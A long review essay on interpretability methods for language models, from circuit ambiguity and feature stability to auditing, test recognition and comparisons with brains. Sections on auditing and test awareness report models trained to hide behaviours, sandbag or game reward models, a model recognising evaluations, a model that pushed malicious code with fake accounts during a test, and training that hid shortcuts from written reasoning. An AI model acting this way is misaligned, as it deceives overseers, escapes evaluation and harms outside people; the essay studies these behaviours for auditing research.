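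Gong and colleagues prove that measuring parts one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measure the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much that effect increases. This ranks one of the eight backups above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative method that examined only the intact model.

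Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups were active all along. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, the researchers varied its strength from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They found that the contribution of a later part usually follows a straight line:

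contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength

With an invented baseline of 1 and slope of −3, the part contributes −2 when the signal is at normal strength, which works against the correct verdict. When the signal is removed, the part contributes 1, which supports the verdict. Its way of responding to the signal has not changed, although it looks like a backup that has just switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two other strengths fairly well.

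They offer this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to exist. Their evidence is good for the tasks they tested, where the amplification effect explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. But they selected parts whose outputs affect words related to truth and falsity, while Rushing and Nanda used a much wider range of text. Whichever explanation is right for a given head, the damage from removing that head may greatly understate what it normally does.

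### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Another difficulty arises even if no part of the network compensates for the removal of another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that still computed exclusive-or after they had removed the rest of the network, and they called these circuits perfect.

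Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling its units as logic gates. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 sets of labels that fitted its activations, which gave 45,543 labelled circuits in total. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. These same activations fit OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5.

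They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that matched its steps. They checked these matches with interchange interventions, a stricter test. They tried just two algorithms for exclusive-or and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

The number of accounts rose steeply with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to do far more than four things, which gives some reason to hope that its circuits are less ambiguous. But Méloux and colleagues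 found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models needs to show why.

A researcher could reduce the number of candidate circuits by accepting only the smallest one that works. He and colleagues tested every subset of the 14 most influential attention heads in each of the six GPT-2 models. In each model, only one set of the smallest sufficient size passed the 90% threshold. In the five models that differed only in random seed, that set was a pair, and no other pair among the model's 10,296 passed. But finding a unique set of heads doesn't establish what they do. Méloux and colleagues also object that an account isn't wrong just because it includes one more unit than another, and in their own networks, choosing the simplest account still left more than one.

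### Features that change between training runs

Researchers often get features like those in the replacement model for Haiku by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large list. The features on that list are not necessarily the ones the model itself uses.

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a standard set of units. Different settings produce broader or narrower features, and Williams and colleagues point out that experimenters have no principled way to choose between them. The features also vary with the random seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known problems.

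The subspaces that features occupy may nevertheless stay the same. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that these subspaces are reproducible from one autoencoder to another even though individual features can change. A subspace is the set of all activation patterns that a group of features can produce. Suppose two units have activations of 4 and 2. One list of features might describe this as 4 of the pattern (1, 0) plus 2 of the pattern (0, 1). Another might describe it as 3 of (1, 1) plus 1 of (1, −1). The two lists have no feature in common, but they can produce the same range of patterns.

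### What measurement can settle

He and colleagues accept that internal evidence can leave a question open, and they try to work out when it does and what would close it. Suppose a signal passes through two hidden units that nobody can record. The first copies its input correctly 90% of the time, and the second copies the first correctly 70% of the time. The final output is right if both copies are right or both are wrong:

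0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

If the units were right 82% and 75% of the time instead, the output would also be right 66% of the time. Recording more trials of the input and output would not distinguish the two cases. But if the experimenter sets the first hidden unit directly, the output should match it 70% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

He and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in a five-unit network with two unrecorded units. However long the recordings lasted, they left about a third of the network's integrated information undetermined, but one intervention on an unrecorded unit removed the ambiguity. In a four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, the same single-step recordings were compatible with anything from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information, and the maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. Someone with a language model's files can record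 every unit but still can't test every prompt.

Testing on too few prompts is a serious source of error. Suppose a researcher claims that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, when the best set's true success rate is 89.5%. In a test on 100 prompts, that set will succeed on 91 or more over a third of the time by luck, and testing other sets makes a misleading score more likely. A study by He and colleagues checked how often the usual practice of treating test scores as true success rates would support claims that were wrong by half a percentage point. It did so 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

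Their alternative is to keep running interventions until the evidence is strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%. In 3,600 trials on GPT-2 models, this procedure never accepted a claim they knew to be false. They then applied it to seven newer models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks that involved choosing names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each live test, they registered the claim, the sets of attention heads they would try and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough. This took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of the totals fell within the predicted range.

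Showing that no smaller set of heads would do is harder, because the researcher has to rule out every one. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between about 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Where He and colleagues had both found a set that worked and ruled out every smaller one, they could certify the exact size of the smallest set. For recalling capitals, the smallest set was two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

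This is a strong answer to the charge that claims about circuits are just impressions, but it covers only part of what an explanation needs. The swaps replaced the heads' outputs at the last token, so they show which heads can carry the answer at that point, but not how the model worked out the answer or what each head contributed.

### Whether several accounts can be right

When many accounts fit the same network, either the methods have failed to find the right one or there is more than one right account. Williams and colleagues' view that different ways of dividing a network may suit different purposes is a form of explanatory pluralism. Méloux and colleagues agree that a useful account may be enough for someone with a practical aim. But they deliberately compared accounts with the same purpose and level of detail, so differences of purpose can't explain their results.

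Experiments might separate the accounts. With the unit that can be read as OR or AND, a researcher can change the activation from 0 to 1, and from 1 to 2, while leaving the rest of the network alone. If only the first change affects anything downstream, the network is using the unit as OR. If both do, neither label is adequate, because the network is using the count of active inputs. Accepting both labels without doing this experiment is premature. The labels that Méloux and colleagues counted only had to fit the units' activations, so interventions like this might eliminate many of them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed interchange interventions.

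The two lists of features are a different case. Anyone can translate one into the other without losing information, so they describe the activations equally well, but one may better match what the network uses. If the next layer responds only to the sum of the two activations, (1, 1) is a better feature for explaining what happens next.

Two perfect circuits can be compatible explanations of the same network. If two separate groups of units can each compute exclusive-or, each group is sufficient, and it would be a mistake to call either one *the* circuit. Stopping the network from computing exclusive-or would require disabling both, just as removing GPT-2's three main name-writing heads still leaves eight others to disable.

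## What internal access adds in direct comparisons

Examining a model's weights and activations takes a lot of work, and the resulting account can still be wrong. To test whether the work is worthwhile, several groups have compared investigators who can look inside a model with those who can't.

What counts as success depends on what the investigator wants to know. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. One investigator might only want to predict which applicants it will refuse next. Another might want to find a hidden cause of its refusals, such as the applicant's postcode. A third might want to explain the mechanism, by finding the parts of the model that carry information about the postcode and showing how they change the decision. The experiments described here tested whether investigators could predict a model's behaviour or find something hidden, and none scored them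 on explaining a mechanism.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

An investigator who uses an internal tool and then works out what a model is doing may give the tool too much credit, because she might have found out just by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They prove that, for the best possible predictor,

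gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(½ × extra information)

The extra information is what the tool adds about the model's decision on a new input, beyond its earlier decisions and its own explanation. If that is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation is already a true and complete account of its rule, the extra information and the gain are both zero. A real investigator may still benefit, because a tool can point her to something she overlooked in the answers.

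To control how much a model reveals about its rule, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some, for example, are given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test, and uses between one and four of the ten facts. A third of the models learned only to make the decisions, a third also learned to give the true reason, and a third also learned to give a false reason based on facts that the rule never uses.

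For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and tried to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 more inputs. In one condition, GPT-5.1 also saw the model's explanations, which the researchers obtained by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". In others, it saw one internal tool's output for the same ten inputs. The table shows the percentage of new decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

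| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity of activations to input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
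| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a slight change in each part of the input would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching is similar but uses different rules to trace that preference back through the layers. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would produce if the model stopped there. Circuit tracing resembles the method Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku.

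When the models' explanations were true, reading them worked better than any internal tool. When the explanations were false, reading them was slightly worse than ignoring them, and relevance patching raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Apart from relevance patching and gradients, no internal tool improved on the ten decisions alone by more than half a point. Each average is uncertain by about two points either way, so the small differences in the table are not reliable.

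Even the best gains look modest next to a simple program that the researchers included for comparison. The program considered only decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. Without any internal access, it scored 77.1% when there was no explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was false. Knowing in advance that the rule was a decision tree therefore helped nearly as much as relevance patching when the explanation was false.

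Internal access helped more with finding which facts the rule used. Zhong and colleagues scored this with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × facts correctly named ÷ (facts named + facts in the rule)

If a rule uses four facts and the investigator names three, two of them correctly, F1 is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised average F1 from 62% to 78%. With four-fact rules, it raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. A four-fact tree contains 15 tests, many with their own numerical threshold, so an investigator can know which facts matter and still predict badly.

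### Why most of the tools failed

The scores from the tools that failed mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them. Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' importance scores for five of the facts in 80 car-buying models. With the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. Colour, for example, might score highly in a model that ignored it. With relevance patching the figures were 3% and 56%, and with gradients 5% and 19%.

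A gradient of this kind describes how the output depends on the input. Two networks that computed exactly the same function would have the same gradients even if their mechanisms differed, and someone could estimate those gradients without the weights by asking about enough slightly different inputs. The successful tools may therefore have served partly as a substitute for more questions. Consistent with this, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when investigators saw only three decisions and had no truthful explanation, and the advantage shrank as they saw more decisions.

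The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It tested 78 versions, and the best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

These results come from a small model with artificial rules. The design also handicapped the behavioural investigators, because they saw ten random inputs and couldn't choose their own. Someone allowed to change one fact at a time might have found the relevant facts without any internal tool. But even with the correct rule, they would not have known how Gemma carried it out. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models contain anything like an explicit decision tree.

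### Auditing clinical models through queries

Two studies from November 2026 did let the investigator choose its questions. In the first, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in most of the data sets, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6, or only when two values were both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had to write a formula that reproduced a network's predictions. In some runs it could do calculations with the network's weights; in others it could only submit made-up patients and see the predictions.

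Astra had a calculation tool in 39 runs on networks with a planted relationship, and it recovered the relationship in all of them, including 12 without access to the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Where Liu and Yang tested the same network with and without access to the weights, the formulas reproduced the same share of the variation in the network's predictions, to two decimal places.

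Being able to calculate mattered much more. When Liu and Yang put the weights in the prompt and removed the tool, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it succeeded in only four of six. It wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described the network's behaviour near one typical patient.

The weights unsurprisingly added little, because the task was to describe the function computed. Liu and Yang showed this by reordering the hidden units of two small networks and reversing the signs of half of them, which changed every weight but not the function. Astra gave almost the same description as before. An investigator does not need to notice the difference between the two exclusive-or networks, A and B, to succeed at this task.

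Only the repair task required access to the weights. One network predicted too few deaths among women farmers over 65 because its training data under-recorded those deaths. Astra had to raise the predictions for that group without changing anyone else's. With the calculation tool, it came close to the requested increase but also changed other patients' predictions. A short script did slightly better.

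The second study, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used records from a real trial of stroke treatments. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. A flawed copy might underestimate the risk for a group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or add a sudden jump in risk at some age or blood pressure. Astra audited every model three times, using only queries and without knowing which ones had flaws.

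Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects, so 23 of 24 models is a more accurate count of its successes. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found the flaw in all 24. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for, but Astra's prompt also listed the three kinds. Neither result shows how well an audit would work on a flaw that nobody had thought of.

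Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the program couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw was still easy to pick out, because Astra listed it first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

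Liu and Yang tested internal access on a much smaller scale, giving Astra the weights of just two neural networks. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% through queries alone. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this doesn't show whether having the weights helps to find one.

There is a further reason why the study can't settle that question. Liu and Yang added each flaw in the software that returned the predictions:

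flawed prediction = model's prediction + planted change

An auditor who examined the weights of a flawed copy would have found nothing wrong with them. The queries showed that the system as a whole was faulty, which is what a hospital most needs to know, but they couldn't show whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

### Searching for hidden behaviour in language models

The clinical models took at most 25 numbers as input and had no way to conceal anything. A language model accepts any text, and developers can train it to hide what it does. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective.

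*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in a 2025 contest found a model's hidden objective. Those three had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts to the model. This is limited evidence for the value of internal access, because only one team worked without it. The successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success can't be credited to the weights alone. In another 2025 contest, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, prompting was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

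People who know the answer can't play such a game again, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

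With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used no internal access, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Two other prompting tools with a helper reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator used the same three techniques without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone, so the helper's large and varied supply of prompts seems to explain the improvement.

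Internal tools helped with some models and made others harder to investigate. On the models that were easiest to investigate, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker kind of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the internal tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average. One tool, which changes activations to make a model more honest, often led the model to confess to things it hadn't done.

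One of the hidden behaviours was to express doubts about regulating AI whenever a specific law came up. In one version, the investigator found this in just one of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in eight with the help of sparse autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. This fits Nanda's report in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than simpler methods at detecting a known concept. However, two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 of the 16 attempts.

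In another case, the investigator had relevant evidence but failed to use it. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its features represented the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as investigators improve. They used Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, so their results may understate what internal tools can offer.

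The best prompting tools also need more access than most users have. Someone with an ordinary chat window can't make a model continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation. The evidence from these tools is still behavioural, since it consists of inputs and outputs, but a developer would have to let the investigator collect it.

AuditBench measures whether an investigator can name a hidden behaviour, but not whether it can explain the mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces inside a model, so behaviours that develop gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find there.

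### Models that recognise a test

Holtzman and Tan's claim that language models have no observer effects is right in that recording an answer doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation normally starts with no memory of the last one. But a model can respond to signs in the prompt that it is being tested, and then its answers may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

Anthropic ran into this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour at all in the company's tests. According to Nanda, the model had realised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference:

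new activations = activations − (activations for "test" − activations for "real user")

Subtracting this pattern seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again. Internal access let them keep the scenario the same and change only how the model responded to it, which would be hard to do with prompts. The subtraction might also have affected other things. To check, researchers can subtract an unrelated pattern of the same size and see whether the behaviour changes as much.

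In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

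In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Asking the model was therefore a bad way to predict its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

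UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because Anthropic had improved their training or because they recognised the test, and a count of attacks fits both explanations equally well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct.

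A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so comparing the runs in which it mentions a test with those in which it doesn't may not isolate the effect of recognition. An experimenter with access to the weights could also try subtracting the internal pattern associated with recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet. If the attacks returned, but didn't return when she subtracted an unrelated pattern, recognition would explain at least part of the improvement. If they didn't return in either case, she would still have to show that the subtraction had worked.

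Behavioural experiments still have value, but experimenters have to control for this, much as psychologists have to allow for people who guess the purpose of a study.

### Written reasoning and self-report

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives investigators much more behaviour to study. Developers can accidentally spoil that evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

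*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 would have been mentioned in the reasoning. By the end there would have been 126, with about 80 mentioned. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

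In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both the rise in shortcuts and the fall in mentions come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures may not apply to Gemini itself. Written reasoning was still useful evidence in that run, since even at the end the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. But the absence of a mention had become weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken a shortcut. Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts from the solutions, which are also behavioural evidence.

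A model's description of itself needs the same kind of check. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 didn't match what researchers found inside it, and the false explanations in Pando led investigators to name facts that the rule never used. Researchers could compare the descriptions with Haiku's internals in the first case and with the rule itself in the second.

Developers may be able to train models to describe themselves better. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2026 technique called introspection adapters, which trains a language model to report behaviours learned during fine-tuning. The technique also worked on models that developers had fine-tuned in very different ways. It combines internal and behavioural evidence, because applying it requires access to the model but its output is text. An investigator would still have to test whether the model does what it reports.

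## Whether facts about brains constrain explanations of language models

Computational neuroscientists require a model to agree with the anatomy and physiology of nervous systems. Whether this neurophysiological constraint applies to a language model depends on what someone wants to explain.

Facts about brains constrain the explanation when someone offers a language model as a theory of how people understand sentences. Someone who wants to know how Llama gets from August to February is explaining a different system, so facts about brains could help only indirectly, for example if anything that learns a human language tends to end up organised in the same way. Researchers have tested that idea by damaging language models and comparing them with patients, and by using language models to predict brain activity.

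### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Its symptoms tend to come in groups. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in short, effortful phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damaged language models showed the same groups of symptoms, that would suggest that the groups come from language itself, or from an organisation that any user of language needs. The reading networks that connectionists damaged in the 1990s were a poor test of this, because their designers had built them to imitate people.

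*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in modern language models. Disrupting components linked to either type led to a more aphasia-like decline than disrupting the same number of random components. So some damage makes a model produce language like that of patients, at least when researchers choose the damage for that purpose.

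Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, studied the general effects of damage to language models. They used five models from three developers, each with about a billion parameters. In each test they zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one component of one layer. Four of the seven components they tested belong to attention and three to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The damaged models then described scenes, answered questions about words and sentences, and repeated phrases. In describing a scene, one model wrote repeatedly that a boy was pushing a girl.

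This produced 112,426 scored outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked them for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia. The table shows how often some of the symptoms appeared.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
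| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also occurred in different combinations in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists labelled by hand, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted a classical syndrome such as Broca's aphasia, while none of the 255 model texts did.

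Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia aren't inherent in the structure of language and depend on how the human brain happens to be organised. Their results are good evidence against the idea that every system that uses language must fail as people do. They are weaker evidence about how far the mechanisms differ, because the damage differed too. A stroke cuts off blood to neighbouring areas, so two symptoms may occur together because one artery feeds both areas. Zeroing random weights in a model has no such effect. The patients also spoke, while the models wrote, and the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition loops.

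The size of the models also matters. When Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers together.

Two months later, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reported a much closer match. Disrupting a model that can process pictures reproduced the mix of naming errors made by stroke survivors, and some disruptions reproduced the full error profile of an individual patient. The main exception was saying a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "sheep" for "sheet". The model made far fewer of these errors than the patients most prone to them.

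The two results are compatible. Roll and colleagues compared the usual effects of many kinds of damage across a range of tasks, while the picture-naming study showed that particular disruptions could match particular patients on one task. The more disruptions researchers try, the more likely they are to find one that reproduces a patient's mix of errors, whatever the mechanism behind it.

### Patients' lesions as an outside standard

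Some researchers want to use evidence from stroke patients to judge explanations of language models. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* that interpretability lacks an external standard. A researcher can show that removing a layer lowers a benchmark score, but the benchmark may have little to do with language. Neurologists, by contrast, have spent over a century learning which kinds of brain damage cause which language problems.

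Fridriksson and colleagues used a database of 410 people with long-term aphasia after a stroke. They had enough information to analyse picture-naming tests from 214 of them and sentence-completion tests from 184. For each of 24 regions on the left side of the brain, they fitted a formula that estimates damage to that region from a person's mix of errors, such as saying "goat" for a sheep. In patients left out of the fitting, the best formula explained about a quarter of the variation in damage.

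They then disrupted one layer at a time of a model with 13 billion parameters, changing some of its weights as follows:

new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

Fridriksson and colleagues gave the disrupted model the same tests as the patients, then entered its errors into the formulas, as they would a patient's, to predict a brain lesion. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five real patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five. The similar patients gave the better match for 67.1% of 1,987 disruptions on picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 on sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance. The average gain in the correlation between predicted and actual lesions was small, at 0.013 on picture naming and 0.071 on sentence completion.

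These results are very weak evidence about how the model works internally. The formulas use only the model's errors, not which layer the researchers disrupted, so two models that made the same errors through different mechanisms would get the same predicted lesion. Even invented errors might yield a prediction that matches real patients' lesions. Suppose a novelist makes up a patient who often says "goat" for "sheep". The formulas would predict the damage typical of such patients, and the five most similar real patients would tend to have that damage, because the final formulas were fitted to those patients. Fridriksson and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee a match, but running invented error profiles through it would show how much the language model contributes.

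The formulas predicted damage to a pathway that neurologists associate with meaning when the model made mostly errors of meaning, and predicted damage to a different pathway when it made mostly errors of sound. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that this division may come from the patients' data and not from the model. They also point out that similar errors can have different causes. A patient who doesn't answer may be trying and failing to find the word, whereas a badly disrupted model may have stopped producing sensible output. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.

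To find out whether the model is organised like the brain, they propose starting instead with each patient's errors and looking for the disruptions to the model that best reproduce them. If patients who have trouble with meaning consistently matched damage to one group of layers, and patients who have trouble with sounds matched damage to another, the location of the damage in the model would become evidence.

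### How researchers measure alignment with the brain

Other researchers compare models with healthy brains. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The recordings came from fMRI, a type of scan that tracks blood oxygen as a slow and indirect measure of neural activity. Yang and colleagues gave the same text to BERT, an early transformer, and saved the 768 activations that one of its layers produced for each word. After allowing for the delay in blood flow, they predicted the activity of each of 416 brain regions with a weighted sum:

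predicted activity = *b*₁ × activation 1 + *b*₂ × activation 2 + … + *b*₇₆₈ × activation 768

They fitted the values of *b* to eight of the nine parts of a person's recording, with a penalty on large values, and used them to predict the ninth. They did this nine times, leaving out a different part each time. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity, averaged over the nine rounds.

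A good score doesn't show that the model and the brain work in the same way, because both are responding to the same words. The two exclusive-or networks have the same problem. Network A has a hidden unit that computes OR, and network B has no such unit. But someone could still use B's hidden units to predict A's:

prediction = 0.5 + 0.5 × (sum of B's two hidden units)

| x | y | B's hidden units | Prediction for A's OR unit | A's OR unit |
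|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.58, although the networks use different algorithms. Real brain scores can be far lower. When Yang and colleagues averaged BERT's scores over each of the brain's large-scale networks, the highest was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14% of the variation in the signal. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect theory would score well below 1.

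Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model and the brain share a sequence of processing steps. Earlier studies had suggested that a model's deeper layers best predict brain regions that do more advanced processing, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern like this across the three languages. They also tested FastText, which gives a word such as "bank" the same numbers whether the sentence is about money or a river. It predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better. BERT's use of context did help a little. In English listeners, its last layer carried information about 46 regions that its context-free first layer lacked. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prediction scores depend largely on word meanings that the model preserves from layer to layer. However, fMRI may be too slow to reveal a rapid sequence of steps, and studies with faster methods have reported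 one.

A score can also come from something unrelated to meaning. Suzuki and Sugawara describe a well-known 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers predicted much of the brain's response to sentences. Even untrained transformers had some success. When Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same scans in 2024, they attributed much of that success to simple properties such as sentence length and a word's position in the sentence.

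*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested for such explanations using recordings from electrodes and magnetic sensors, which are faster than fMRI. One control shifted the model's activations in time so they no longer lined up with the words people were hearing. If the shifted activations predict brain activity equally well, the score can't depend on how the model processes those words. The model improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the best control.

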